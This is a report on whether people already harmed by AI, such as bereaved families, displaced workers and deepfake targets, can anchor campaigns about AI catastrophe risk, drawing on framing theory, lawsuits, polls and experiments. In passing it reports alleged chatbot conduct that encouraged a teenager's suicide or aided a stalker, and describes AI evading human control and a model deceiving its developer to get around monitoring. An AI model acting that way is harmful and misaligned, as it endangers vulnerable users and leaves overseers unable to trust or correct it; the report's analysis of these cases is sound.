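# Present-day victims of AI and whether their claims can carry concern about catastrophe

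## What an injustice frame is, and why AI catastrophe has no obvious victims

Some researchers and campaigners worry about catastrophe risk, the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause mass death, human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. No such catastrophe has happened, but a growing number of people say that AI companies have already harmed them, and they are seeking redress in court, in legislatures or in the press. They include bereaved families, workers, artists, the targets of fake sexual images and the people who label the data AI systems learn from.

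Some of the campaigners who worry about catastrophe now want to organise around these claimants. Until recently they had little need of the public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that for about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on nonprofits and grants that pressed elite institutions to take extinction seriously. Advocates have since turned to social media videos, encouraged by discontent with AI companies among supporters of both main US parties. Sociologists have studied for decades what moves people to act, and they think victims play a large part.

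### Why indignation needs someone to blame

In *Talking Politics*, the sociologist William Gamson (1992) asked why people who seem to have good reason to protest often don't. Part of his answer was that they lack a "collective action frame", a shared understanding of an issue that makes acting together seem possible and right. He argued that such a frame has three components. Injustice is moral indignation, which involves emotion as well as a judgment about what is fair. Agency is the belief that "we" can change the situation. Identity is the sense of who "we" are, usually in opposition to a "they" with different interests or values.

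On this account, indignation needs a human target. In *Constructing Social Protest* (1995), Gamson gave the example of rain on a parade, which people may call unfair, though nobody can stay angry at the weather. People learn to put up with suffering they trace to luck, nature or "the system", but they almost always become angry when they trace it to the selfish or malicious acts of someone they can identify. The target can be a corporation or a government agency, and its motive can be greed or indifference instead of malice. The target need not be a free agent, so people can blame a company that acts under pressure from its rivals, provided that the company has some part in the harm.

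The political scientist Pauline Ketelaars tested the claim on real protesters in *What Strikes the Responsive Chord?* (2016). She broke the leaflets for 29 street demonstrations in Belgium, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom into 583 statements, then checked which of these turned up when some 5,500 demonstrators explained in their own words why they had come. When a leaflet blamed an abstract cause, such as privatisation or people's attitudes, about 13 percent of demonstrators repeated the blame, compared with 22 percent for a general actor, such as "banks", and 35 percent for a particular politician, party or organisation. Statements about daily life were also repeated more often than remote or technical ones, by 13 percent to 7. Because the sample included only people already at marches, and the marches were fairly large and peaceful, the results show which arguments stuck with protesters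 but can't show which ones brought them out.

Gamson worried that a concrete target could lead people to blame an easy culprit and miss the conditions that produced the harm. He thought news reporting encouraged this mistake because reporters tell stories about individuals. In experiments by the political scientist Shanto Iyengar, which Gamson cites, viewers who saw a public problem presented through particular cases became less likely to hold officials responsible for it. Anger also tends to fade once the culprit is gone. Gamson advised finding targets who are human enough to be angry at and who can also affect the wider conditions. That is a demanding standard for a campaign on catastrophe risk. A parent who sues one company supplies a human target, but the suit may never affect how that company builds its most powerful systems.

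Suffering the same harm does not make people see themselves as a group, either. Iyengar and Donald Kinder showed volunteers edited television news with varying amounts of coverage of civil rights, Social Security and unemployment, then asked them to name the country's most important problems. Coverage of civil rights especially affected Black viewers, and coverage of Social Security especially affected elderly viewers. Unemployed viewers responded to stories about unemployment no differently from people with jobs. Gamson took this to mean that being Black or elderly gives people a collective identity, while being out of work does not. The finding is old and comes from the United States, but it is a reason to doubt that workers displaced by AI will act as a group simply because there are many of them.

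### Diagnosis, remedy and the call to act

Two other American sociologists, David Snow and Robert Benford, treated framing as work that activists do. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000), their review of the field, divides this work into diagnosis (what is wrong and who is to blame), prognosis (what to do about it) and motivation (why the listener should join in). Combining these ideas with Gamson's, we can define an injustice frame as an account of a problem that names people wronged, someone to blame and a remedy.

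Benford and Snow report that the way a movement identifies a problem tends to narrow the range of solutions that look reasonable. If the problem is that a chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide, age checks and crisis warnings are natural solutions, but limits on training more powerful models would need much more argument.

How well a frame "resonates" with an audience depends on its credibility and salience. A frame is more credible when campaigners act consistently with their claims, when they can point to evidence in the world, and when the audience trusts the speakers. It is more salient when the values at stake matter to the audience, and when it matches their everyday experience and fits familiar stories in their culture. Warnings about AI catastrophe have some of these strengths, since eminent scientists deliver them and stories about machines turning on their makers are old. But they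 match everyday experience poorly, and until a disaster occurs the evidence consists of forecasts, laboratory tests and lesser incidents. Benford and Snow offer most of these conditions as hypotheses and note that few researchers had studied failed framing attempts, so the list is a reasonable guide for campaigners but a poor basis for predicting success.

Snow, Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, described four ways organisations align their account of the world with that of possible supporters. One of these, frame bridging, matters for the rest of this report. It links two grievances that are compatible in outlook but have no organisational connection. Benford and Snow's example is a West German campaign against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, whose activists tied their case to those of peace,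 ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups. Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, the sociologists who studied that campaign, suggested that a frame covering more problems can mobilise more groups, but only if people can plausibly connect the problems.

Bridging differs from frame extension, in which a movement widens its own account to include concerns that matter to potential recruits. Benford and Snow found that extension often causes quarrels within a movement about purity and turf. A safety group that allies with bereaved parents is bridging, while one that starts to present itself as a child-protection group is extending its frame and can expect quarrels among its own members.

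### What catastrophe risk lacks

The lawyers and advocates who work on the worst outcomes usually speak of existential risk. According to *Existential Advocacy* (Bliss, 2024), a study that included 53 interviews, they mean events that would cause human extinction or otherwise permanently destroy a meaningful existence for future generations. Catastrophe risk is wider, since it also covers events such as a pandemic from an AI-designed pathogen that kills hundreds of millions of people but does not destroy civilisation. Bliss lists several routes to disaster, including AI systems that spread the knowledge needed for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks that wreck critical infrastructure, and machines that surpass human intelligence and evade human control.

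AI catastrophe falls short of Gamson's components first because nobody has died in one, so no survivor or bereaved relative can testify. Many of the people at risk do not exist yet. One of Bliss's interviewees said that future generations, as the aggrieved group, can't chime in "because: no time travel". Another described lawmakers who ask how they can think about extinction with "so many crocodiles closer to the boat".

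The second gap concerns identity, because an AI catastrophe would make everyone a victim. One of Bliss's interviewees called the effort to prevent extinction in some ways the most inclusive movement of all, but Gamson would have seen that breadth as a weakness. He argued that an appeal to all humankind, which he called an "aggregate frame", turns "we" into a pool of separate individuals and leaves no clear "they". Victor Zhenyi Wang (2024) makes a similar complaint in *Contesting AI Safety*, that talk of existential safety never specifies whose safety is at stake. He cites Kamala Harris, then US vice president, who asked at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain whether explicit deepfakes from an abusive partner were not existential for the woman in them.

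An injustice frame also needs someone to blame, but some of the companies a campaign would accuse say they share the worry. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In 2023 he, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the three most-cited AI researchers signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Campaigners usually accuse an industry of hiding a danger, but these companies have announced it. Still, this is the easiest gap to close, and much easier than finding people who have suffered. Gamson's villains can be merely selfish, and pressure from competitors does not excuse them. A company that believes its product might kill everyone, and builds it anyway because a rival otherwise would, fits his description rather well.

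Protest so far largely fits this analysis. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction, with a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. About 300 people came to the protest, held in London in February 2026. The petition gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing takes less effort than marching, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the petitioners had a site, an opponent and a decision they could reverse.

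A campaign without victims is still possible. Benford and Snow dispute Gamson's claim that every collective action frame contains an injustice component. They doubt that religious, self-help and identity movements need one, though they accept that injustice frames appear in nearly all movements for political or economic change. One of Gamson's own findings is also awkward for his theory. He found that injustice frames were barely visible in media coverage of nuclear power, yet the protesters became prominent and stayed so.

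The campaign against nuclear weapons in the 1980s comes closer still, since its activists also feared a catastrophe that had not happened, though Hiroshima had shown what the weapons did. Benford, who studied the campaign, found peace groups bitterly divided over whether to blame runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism or the superpowers. He also found that the more activists stressed how severe and urgent the threat was, the less they felt able to do anything about it. They overcame this by appealing to duty. Campaigners on AI catastrophe could do the same, but they would then depend on people willing to act without much hope of success.

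### The climate precedent and the claimants

The climate movement had a similar problem, and advocates see its answer as a precedent. A good part of its moral case concerned future generations. American community groups, which had fought pollution in their own neighbourhoods since the 1980s, offered a different language, that of environmental justice. Schlosberg and Collins (2014), in *From environmental to climate justice*, describe how a grassroots idea of climate justice grew from their movement, distinct from the theories of philosophers and the policy proposals of large environmental organisations. After the Copenhagen summit of 2009, much of the wider movement took up the phrase, though groups meant very different things by it. Climate Outreach's *Communicating climate justice with young adults in Europe*, which draws on a 2021 survey of more than 6,000 people, describes the approach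 as one that would "centre the people who are most affected". In Climate Communications' *The Rise of the Youth Climate Movement*, an organiser with Fridays for Future, the school-strike movement, spoke of a shift towards amplifying people on the front lines of the crisis. Trott (2024), who interviewed teenage activists in the United States, notes that young people still give injustice between generations as a key reason for taking part. The same gases harm a flood victim today and a child born in 2100, but people dispute whether a chatbot suicide and a loss of human control share a cause in anything like that way, which weakens the parallel with AI.

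Five groups of claimants could serve as a campaign's anchor, the group whose case it centres on. Families are suing chatbot makers over suicides and other harm that followed long conversations with the software. Workers say employers have replaced them with AI or used it to cut their pay. Artists and authors accuse AI companies of copying their work to train models without permission or payment. Targets of sexual deepfakes, most of them women and girls, have found their faces in fake explicit images made with AI. Data labelers and content moderators, many in low-wage countries, sort the material that AI systems learn from, and some say the work is underpaid and has traumatised them.

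Advocates disagree about what would happen if one of these groups became the public face of a campaign on catastrophe risk. Optimists expect carry-over, in which concern or political support won by a present victim's case extends to measures against catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) argues that organising people around everyday harms makes AI a more pressing political issue and so creates demand for structural regulation. *Where is the AI safety movement?* (2025), written by the research group Social Change Lab for Waging Nonviolence, urges campaigners to connect insiders' warnings about extinction with the Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 and wrongful arrests caused by biased algorithms. This is frame bridging, though the article does not use the term.

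The opposite expectation is that a present victim's case diverts attention, money or legislative effort from catastrophe risk. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), safety advocates have long feared that everyday concerns could push extinction out of legislation, while the organiser Alex McCoy sees those concerns as what people feel now. The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), opposes a popular movement of any kind. In a LessWrong discussion of big-tent protests on AI, one commenter found present harms more of a distraction than a help when they are unconnected to the problem of aligning AI with human intentions, but would feel differently if good, politically feasible policies already existed and needed only a coalition to pass them. On this view, the value of allies depends on having something specific to ask for.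 Both expectations could come true at once, since a lawsuit might make voters care about AI in general and still end in a narrow law that leaves legislators feeling they have dealt with the subject.

Many people who work on present harms think the diversion already runs the other way, with the movement against existential risk drawing attention from current injustices. Bliss records this criticism, and *Whose Safety?* (2026) extends it to the safety frameworks in which AI companies set out when a risk obliges them to act. Most of these frameworks leave out discrimination, though Nvidia's is one of two exceptions. A new campaign would need such critics among its allies, and they have reason to ask why its organisers have only now taken an interest in present harms. Benford and Snow's point about conduct that agrees with claims applies here, as does Gamson's warning that organisers can set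 off a burst of anger with the right photograph or slogan, but that people who feel manipulated lose the sense that they can act for themselves.

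## Seven tests for a group of claimants

An advocate who wants to build a campaign on catastrophe risk around people AI has already harmed needs a group that can win public support in its own right, and some of that support must extend to preventing catastrophe. Tests 1 to 4 assess how well a group can win support, and rely on Gamson's account of what makes people angry enough to act. Tests 5 to 7 assess how much of that support would carry over. The tests don't give exact scores, and two fair-minded people could rate the same group differently, but they would know which test they disagreed about.

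### Strength as an anchor

Test 1 is whether the campaign can point to identifiable people whom AI has already harmed. The evidence is a record that ties one person's injury to one product, such as chat logs, medical notes or a dismissal letter. The person does not need to be named publicly. Michigan Public (2026) reported on a lawsuit over sexual images of minors in which all five plaintiffs appear as Jane Doe, and a court can still establish who they are and what happened to them. Campaigners make a mistake if they count everyone who uses a product as harmed by it, or repeat a complaint as though a court had accepted it. A complaint is one side's account, written by its lawyers before any trial.

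For test 2, the harm must trace back to a decision by an AI company. The evidence is strongest when the company had a clear alternative. For example, Matthew and Maria Raine filed the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam killed himself. They allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm but never cut off a conversation, although ChatGPT automatically refused requests for copyrighted material. If that is right, OpenAI had already built the safeguard but used it to protect copyright instead.

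The images case is harder. The people who allegedly made the pictures include one plaintiff's male friend and another's stepfather, according to Michigan Public. The plaintiffs accuse the AI companies of producing the material, but many listeners will blame the stepfather first. Lawyers tend to sue whoever can pay, so a lawsuit against a company is weak evidence that the company is to blame. A better question is what the company could have done differently and how much that would have reduced the chance of harm.

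Test 3 is whether the group is organised and willing to speak. Alex McCoy, the organiser quoted by Transformer, says campaigns should centre the people most affected because they "are going to fight the hardest". A campaigner can check that prediction by asking whether the claimants have an organisation with members, whether they have testified, and whether they came back after the first hearing. Doe (2025), a mother from East Texas who is suing the chatbot company Character.AI, its founders and Google, testified to a US Senate committee, so anonymous claimants can still speak.

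Signatures are weaker evidence. Parents' groups, the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, and so did PauseAI and ControlAI, which both campaign on extinction. These groups are evidently willing to appear together. But an endorsement takes an organisation very little effort, and a union or charity may have few members whom AI has harmed. Creating the group oneself is a worse mistake than relying on signatures. Leicht warns that politicians discount support they can trace to a funder, and wrote in 2025 that senior US officials were already watching where AI safety money went.

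Test 4 is public sympathy, meaning that people side with the claimants against the company. Many people feel sorry for a victim but blame nobody, or blame the victim's parents. A good survey would show people the claim and the company's best reply, then ask who was responsible. Polls about topics are a poor substitute. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, messages about jobs and children did best among 1,063 participants, but someone who worries about children in general may still think that a particular parent should have been watching.

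Weak cases can also use up sympathy. *Legal assistance for victims of AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed a charity that would fund lawsuits, partly to scare investors away from AI. One commenter said that suits over something like chatbot "gaslighting" would add noise and distract from more important matters, and suggested focusing on stronger cases.

### Carry-over

A group passes test 5 if whatever harmed it could also cause a catastrophe. One way to check is to ask whether removing the suspected cause would make both outcomes less likely. Plaintiffs' lawyers have begun to argue that haste is such a cause. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google event by one day, and squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week. The staff who had to hurry included the team that checks models for catastrophic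 risks. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) blames another ChatGPT user's near-death on the company's ambition to dominate the market, and cites the board's brief removal of Sam Altman.

A stalking case links present-day harm to catastrophe more directly. According to Edelson (2026), the law firm that brought the case, a woman alleges that ChatGPT helped her former partner fabricate psychological reports about her. She also alleges that OpenAI's safety system had earlier flagged him for "mass casualty weapons", and that a human reviewer then restored his account. If so, the same careless review could let through a stalker or someone planning an attack with a pathogen.

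The danger in test 5 is choosing a cause so broad that it fits everything. *We are fighting a shared battle*, another forum post, traces existential and lesser harms alike to the power of the companies. McCoy similarly calls job losses, surveillance and harm to children "symptoms" of rule by unaccountable billionaires. They may be right, but the same could be said of most corporate wrongs, and it does little to predict which claimants will come to care about loss of human control. Even the argument that haste causes both kinds of harm can fail. If OpenAI had taken more time, it might have spent months testing GPT-4o for help with bioweapons and still released a chatbot that flattered lonely teenagers.

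Test 6 is remedy overlap, or how much catastrophe risk would fall if the claimants won everything they ask for. The answer is in the last pages of a complaint, where plaintiffs list what they want from the court, and in the text of the bills they support. Speeches are a poor guide because nearly everyone asks for "safety". The Raines want age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods, refusals that users cannot get around, warnings about dependency and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Only the audits resemble anything that catastrophe campaigners ask for, but the monitor would be checking compliance with the rest of the list.

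Test 7 is whether the claim would outlast a settlement or a narrow law. The best evidence is what claimants did after an earlier win. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over its use of copyrighted books, which Edelson, part of the winning team, calls the largest reported recovery of its kind. Broader copyright suits against other companies followed, so the grievance outlasted the settlement, though the authors Anthropic paid have less reason to go on. In October 2025, Character.AI decided to bar children from its chatbots, so parents who wanted exactly that now need a new demand. The consumer group Public Citizen called the decision right but belated.

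New plaintiffs can keep arriving without forming a lasting movement if each one leaves after being paid. Leicht suggests that a better sign of a lasting movement is a measure of success that stays relevant as laws change. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because they can always judge their progress by roadside deaths. He thinks AI safety has no such measure. Some claimants do, since a family campaign can count deaths, but that count would not track the risk of extinction.

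### What the common demands would do

The table ranks seven common demands by remedy overlap, from least to most. The order is a matter of judgment, and the middle rows are the most open to dispute.

| Demand | Would it reduce catastrophe risk? | What would raise the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Age limits | No. Adults go on using the same models | Very little |
| Takedown duties | No. They begin after someone has made the image | A duty on developers to check what a model can produce |
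| Licensing fees | Slightly, by making training more expensive | A right to refuse, or deletion of models trained on disputed data |
| Compensation | Somewhat, if the sums change how companies build products | Extra damages for near misses |
| Incident reporting | Yes, if the definition covers warning signs of catastrophe | One law that covers both individual injuries and such signs |
| Testing before release | Yes, if the tests cover dangerous capabilities | Power to delay a release, and tests before internal use |
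| A halt to training | Yes, if rivals halt too | Agreement between governments |

Some campaigners want to use copyright to restrict AI companies, not just to charge them. In Manifund's *Facilitate lawsuits to restrict corporate AI scaling*, a request for funding, the organisers count more than 25 organisations acting for communities whose data AI companies have taken. The organisers would start with those communities' cases because copyright, privacy and contract violations are easier to prove than negligence. The plan depends on judges ordering more than payment, because a rich company can buy a licence.

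Compensation ranks higher because a company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it. But that reason disappears when the harm is catastrophic. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance, so it has no financial reason to care whether the toll might be higher. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposes three remedies, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice of a talk: strict liability, under which plaintiffs need not prove carelessness; compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities; and punitive damages.

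The Institute for Law & AI explains that courts would award the punitive damages in "near miss" cases, where a system does harm small enough to pay for but connected with a much larger risk. A suicide linked to a chatbot should count as a near miss only if the precautions that would have prevented it would also have reduced the larger risk. The institute concedes that some catastrophes may come without warning shots, and that liability can't make a lab pay for pushing other labs to rush.

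Two groups can both demand incident reporting and want different laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires companies that train the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. They have 24 hours to alert the authorities if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event count:

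- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that leads to injury or death
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law limits to single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that leads to injury or death
- a model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk

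One teenager's suicide after months of conversation would probably fall under none of these. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI comes closer to SB 53 in one respect. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state wants to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe, and SB 53 already forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

Testing before release also raises the question of what to test for. The Raines note that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on a self-harm test made of single questions, but 73.5 percent when OpenAI later tested it over whole conversations. A more realistic suicide test would not show whether a model can help build a weapon, but a regulator with the power to delay a release until the company finishes its tests could use that power for either purpose. SB 53 does not go that far. It requires large developers to publish summaries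 of their own assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. Leicht adds that keeping advanced models for internal use may look like a victory for safety but be counterproductive.

A halt to training would do the most, but few claimants ask for one. The demand also becomes outdated quickly if campaigners tie it to a fixed threshold. Leicht gives the example of a movement that had insisted on a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a limit of about 10^25 training operations. By 2025, he thought either demand was unworkable.

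### Why a strong anchor may carry little

Specific claims do well on tests 1 to 4. A claim that involves one child, one product and one fix that a legislature can pass within a session makes a good anchor, but the matter ends once the fix passes. Other groups have the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for preventing very powerful AI from causing catastrophe, resigned within days of the GPT-4o launch and complained publicly that safety had taken a back seat to products. Researchers like him share both a cause and a remedy with catastrophe campaigners, but few people would march on their behalf.

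Adding up the seven scores would therefore be a mistake. A group's strength as an anchor determines how many people a campaign moves, and carry-over determines what share of them go on to act against catastrophe risk. The campaign gains the product of these two numbers, minus the supporters it loses by changing its message.

Suppose a campaign sends a message about catastrophe to 100,000 people, and 2,000 of them act, say by writing to a legislator. A victim-led message to the same people would get 10,000 to act, but 800 of the original 2,000 would now act only for the victims. If *c* is the share of the 10,000 who also take up catastrophe risk and would not have done so otherwise, the net gain is 10,000*c* − 800. The campaign breaks even when *c* is 8 percent. At 15 percent, it gains 1,500 people and loses 800, a net gain of 700.

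The result depends on how much each supporter does as well as on how many there are. If each of the 800 had done three times as much for the cause as a newcomer will, the break-even point rises to 24 percent, and a carry-over of 15 percent leaves the campaign worse off.

The sum's most serious omission is legislators, because laws depend on what a few hundred officeholders think the public wants. Ten thousand letters about a bereaved family might lead to an age-check law, after which the committee might move on to another subject and ignore the 1,500 converts. Leicht argues that the looser the link between a movement's motives and a particular policy, the more easily politicians can satisfy the movement with a different policy. The number of supporters may also matter less than the sum implies. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* argues against leading with extinction in public,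 but credits a three-person team at ControlAI with using it to persuade more than a hundred parliamentarians. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* also reports tangible results from the insider approach.

Credibility is missing too. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* gives the example of someone who warns of an approaching asteroid and also campaigns about zoning, so that listeners start to doubt the asteroid. The essay argues against taking up unrelated causes such as housing, so chatbot victims are a milder case, but a campaign that switched from extinction to parental controls might well lose credibility in the same way.

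Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, note that funders have little evidence about which strategies reduce extreme risks, because the disasters are rare and lie in the future. Carry-over is easier to observe. A campaign could divide a mailing list at random into three groups, send one the catastrophe message, another the victim-led message and the third nothing, then count the letters each group writes. Subtracting the third group's count from each of the other two gives the 2,000 and the 10,000. To measure carry-over, the campaign would wait a few weeks, ask all three groups to write about catastrophe risk, and compare the response of the victim-led group with that of the group that received nothing. Diversion needs a separate trial on people who have already acted on catastrophe, since the same person can't respond to both messages afresh. In the example,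 2 percent of the list act on catastrophe under one message and 2.7 percent under the other, and a campaign would need roughly 7,500 people in each group to detect that gap reliably.

A survey is a cheaper test. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a book talk at Harvard before and after the event, asking how large they thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved. It also compared people by how familiar they already were with the subject. A campaign should make the same comparison, because it could lose its existing supporters. People who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, though, and those who change their minds there may never write a letter.

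There are too few legislators for a trial of this size. Before the first meeting, a campaign could instead record which AI bills each one supports. A year later, it could check whether those who took up the claimants' cause had become more or less likely than their colleagues to back limits on dangerous models.

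## What experiments show about present harms and fear of catastrophe

Nobody has measured carry-over directly, but researchers have run several studies that bear on how large it might be.

### What people worry about

Polls on AI nearly always find more worry about present harms than about extinction, but they differ on which present harm worries people most. The Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on human relationships and 57 percent about its effect on jobs. Futurism reported that deepfakes were the top concern among more than 1,400 Californians. When Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) asked Americans to explain in their own words why they thought AI unsafe, their main reasons were false information, misuse by bad actors, and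 too little control and regulation. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions, since people given a list of harms are reminded to worry about whatever is on it.

Question wording matters even more for catastrophe. In Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), people named, unprompted, the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next century. Only 9 percent mentioned AI, about as many as mentioned natural disasters, while 58 percent named climate change and 42 percent nuclear weapons. But *From Catastrophic to Concrete* reports that around 60 percent say yes when pollsters ask directly whether they worry about losing control of AI. Many people evidently find the danger believable when asked about it but seldom think of it otherwise.

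Sources disagree about whether that 60 percent has been falling. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that concern about loss of control fell from 67 percent to 36 percent in two years, citing the Seismic survey. But Seismic questioned people only once, in June 2025, so showing a fall would require an earlier poll. Unless both polls asked the same question, the gap could come from the wording. Philip Trippenbach of Seismic and his co-authors cite the same survey in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* and describe concern as holding steady. When the Seismic Foundation announced the results, it said concern about AI was close to breaking into the mainstream, which would be surprising if the figure had just nearly halved.

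The steady 60 percent is therefore the better number to plan on, although it comes from several polls with different questions. General unease about AI has risen slightly. The share of British adults who see more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48 percent in October 2023 to 52 percent in June 2026, according to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*. In the United States, concern rose from 30 to 33 percent in a year, according to Axios' *Americans are using and worrying about AI more than ever, survey finds* (2025).

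### Which warnings people choose

Trippenbach and his co-authors wanted to know which worries would lead to action. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. They used maximum difference scaling, in which each respondent saw four randomly drawn messages at a time and picked the most and the least compelling. Respondents did this 15 times, so each saw the average message about three times. A message scores above zero if people pick it as the most compelling more often than as the least compelling. This method avoids a problem with ratings, which is that people who rate messages one at a time tend to give all of them high marks.

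Jobs ranked first and children second. The three messages about children had similar scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the phrasing. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of inequality and mental health. They did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Mass death from an AI-designed weapon is also a catastrophe risk, so these Americans turned away from messages about extinction rather than catastrophe in general. The authors suspect that fears about world events raised the score, and the survey took place just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack.

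The scores can't show whether concern about present harms carries over to catastrophe, because they only compare the messages with each other. One message would score lowest even if all 18 would move people to protest. Nobody asked the respondents afterwards what they thought about catastrophe, and someone who chose the jobs message every time may want only retraining. The authors accept that concern about everyday harms doesn't automatically lead to concern about catastrophe. They present the step from one to the other as plausible, but one that campaigners would have to work at.

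Their closest thing to evidence of carry-over is Google search data. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the extinction statement of 2023 and the British safety summit, then rose sharply when the press covered chatbot suicides in August 2025. Searches for "AI extinction" also rose that month, which they attribute to the suicide stories. If they are right, some people who read about a teenager's suicide went on to search for AI extinction. However, the paper dates the peak in extinction searches to mid-August and the suicide coverage to late August, and on those dates the coverage could not have caused the peak.

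### Which warnings people act on

Social Change Lab ran a larger test in March 2026. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes it as a randomised, preregistered trial (the researchers fixed their hypotheses beforehand). They had 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The lab's own short account, in ZNetwork's *The data center fight is going global*, says that it tested 11 arguments and also ranks the environment first, jobs much lower and extinction last.

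The index's top score of exactly 100 suggests that the researchers scaled every result against the strongest one. If so, a score of 14 means that extinction did far worse than environmental harm, but not that 14 percent of people were willing to act on it. If each participant read one argument, about 300 people read each, which is enough to distinguish the top of the list from the bottom but not to rank arguments with similar scores in the middle.

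Even so, this trial came closer to real behaviour than the American one, because more than a quarter of participants signed a genuine petition for AI regulation. The lab had admitted in its funding proposal on Manifund that messages that work in a controlled setting might not mobilise anyone outside it.

Jobs did much better in the American study than in the British one. This may be partly because Trippenbach's team had no environmental theme to compete with jobs. Their focus groups suggest another explanation. People cared deeply about their jobs but seldom connected the threat with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain, so in Gamson's terms they had a grievance but nobody to blame.

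Environmental harm also complicates the choice among the five groups of claimants, because none of them mainly complains about it. The complaints come from people who live near data centres.

Anger was the emotion most closely tied to action in the British trial, ahead of fear and anxiety, as Gamson would have predicted. But the researchers did not randomly assign participants to be made angry, and people who get angry easily may be readier to act for other reasons.

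In an American experiment, Brodeur and colleagues (2025) gave 2,142 people messages about AI and the environment. Negative messages raised support for regulation and lowered support for subsidies, and it made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them. This is encouraging for people who argue that concern about present harms carries over to catastrophe, but a voter can want regulation because of electricity bills and have no opinion about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

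### Whether one fear crowds out another

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

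In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential danger from AI. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the groups would differ only in what the news was about. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms and, in later versions, how likely the harms were within ten years and how much they would matter.

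The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms, which rose by 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third. After correction for the number of tests, the 0.12 rise was small enough to be chance.

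One result favoured the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential danger rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which after correction just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). In the third experiment, run partly to check the earlier results, the difference was 0.11 in the other direction, indistinguishable from zero. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses, so a stray result or two was to be expected. Their conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction is fair. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

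Advocates sometimes cite the study for a broader claim, as the LessWrong essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* does for the view in its title. But Hoes and Gilardi tested whether attention to catastrophe affects concern about present harms. A campaign built around bereaved families would need the effect to run the other way, from a present harm to concern about catastrophe.

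There is no reason to expect the two effects to match. A reader who learns that AI might escape human control has grounds to distrust AI in general, including the software that screens job applications, but a story about one chatbot may change only what readers think of chatbots.

The Zurich data could still help show whether reading about present harms affects concern about catastrophe, which is the direction campaigners care about. One group read only about present harms and then rated existential risks along with everyone else. The published article charts that group's ratings in the third experiment, but the effects it estimates in the text all come from the existential headlines. The data and code are in a public archive, so a researcher could compare that group with the control group without new fieldwork. The earlier experiments also recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible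 AI development.

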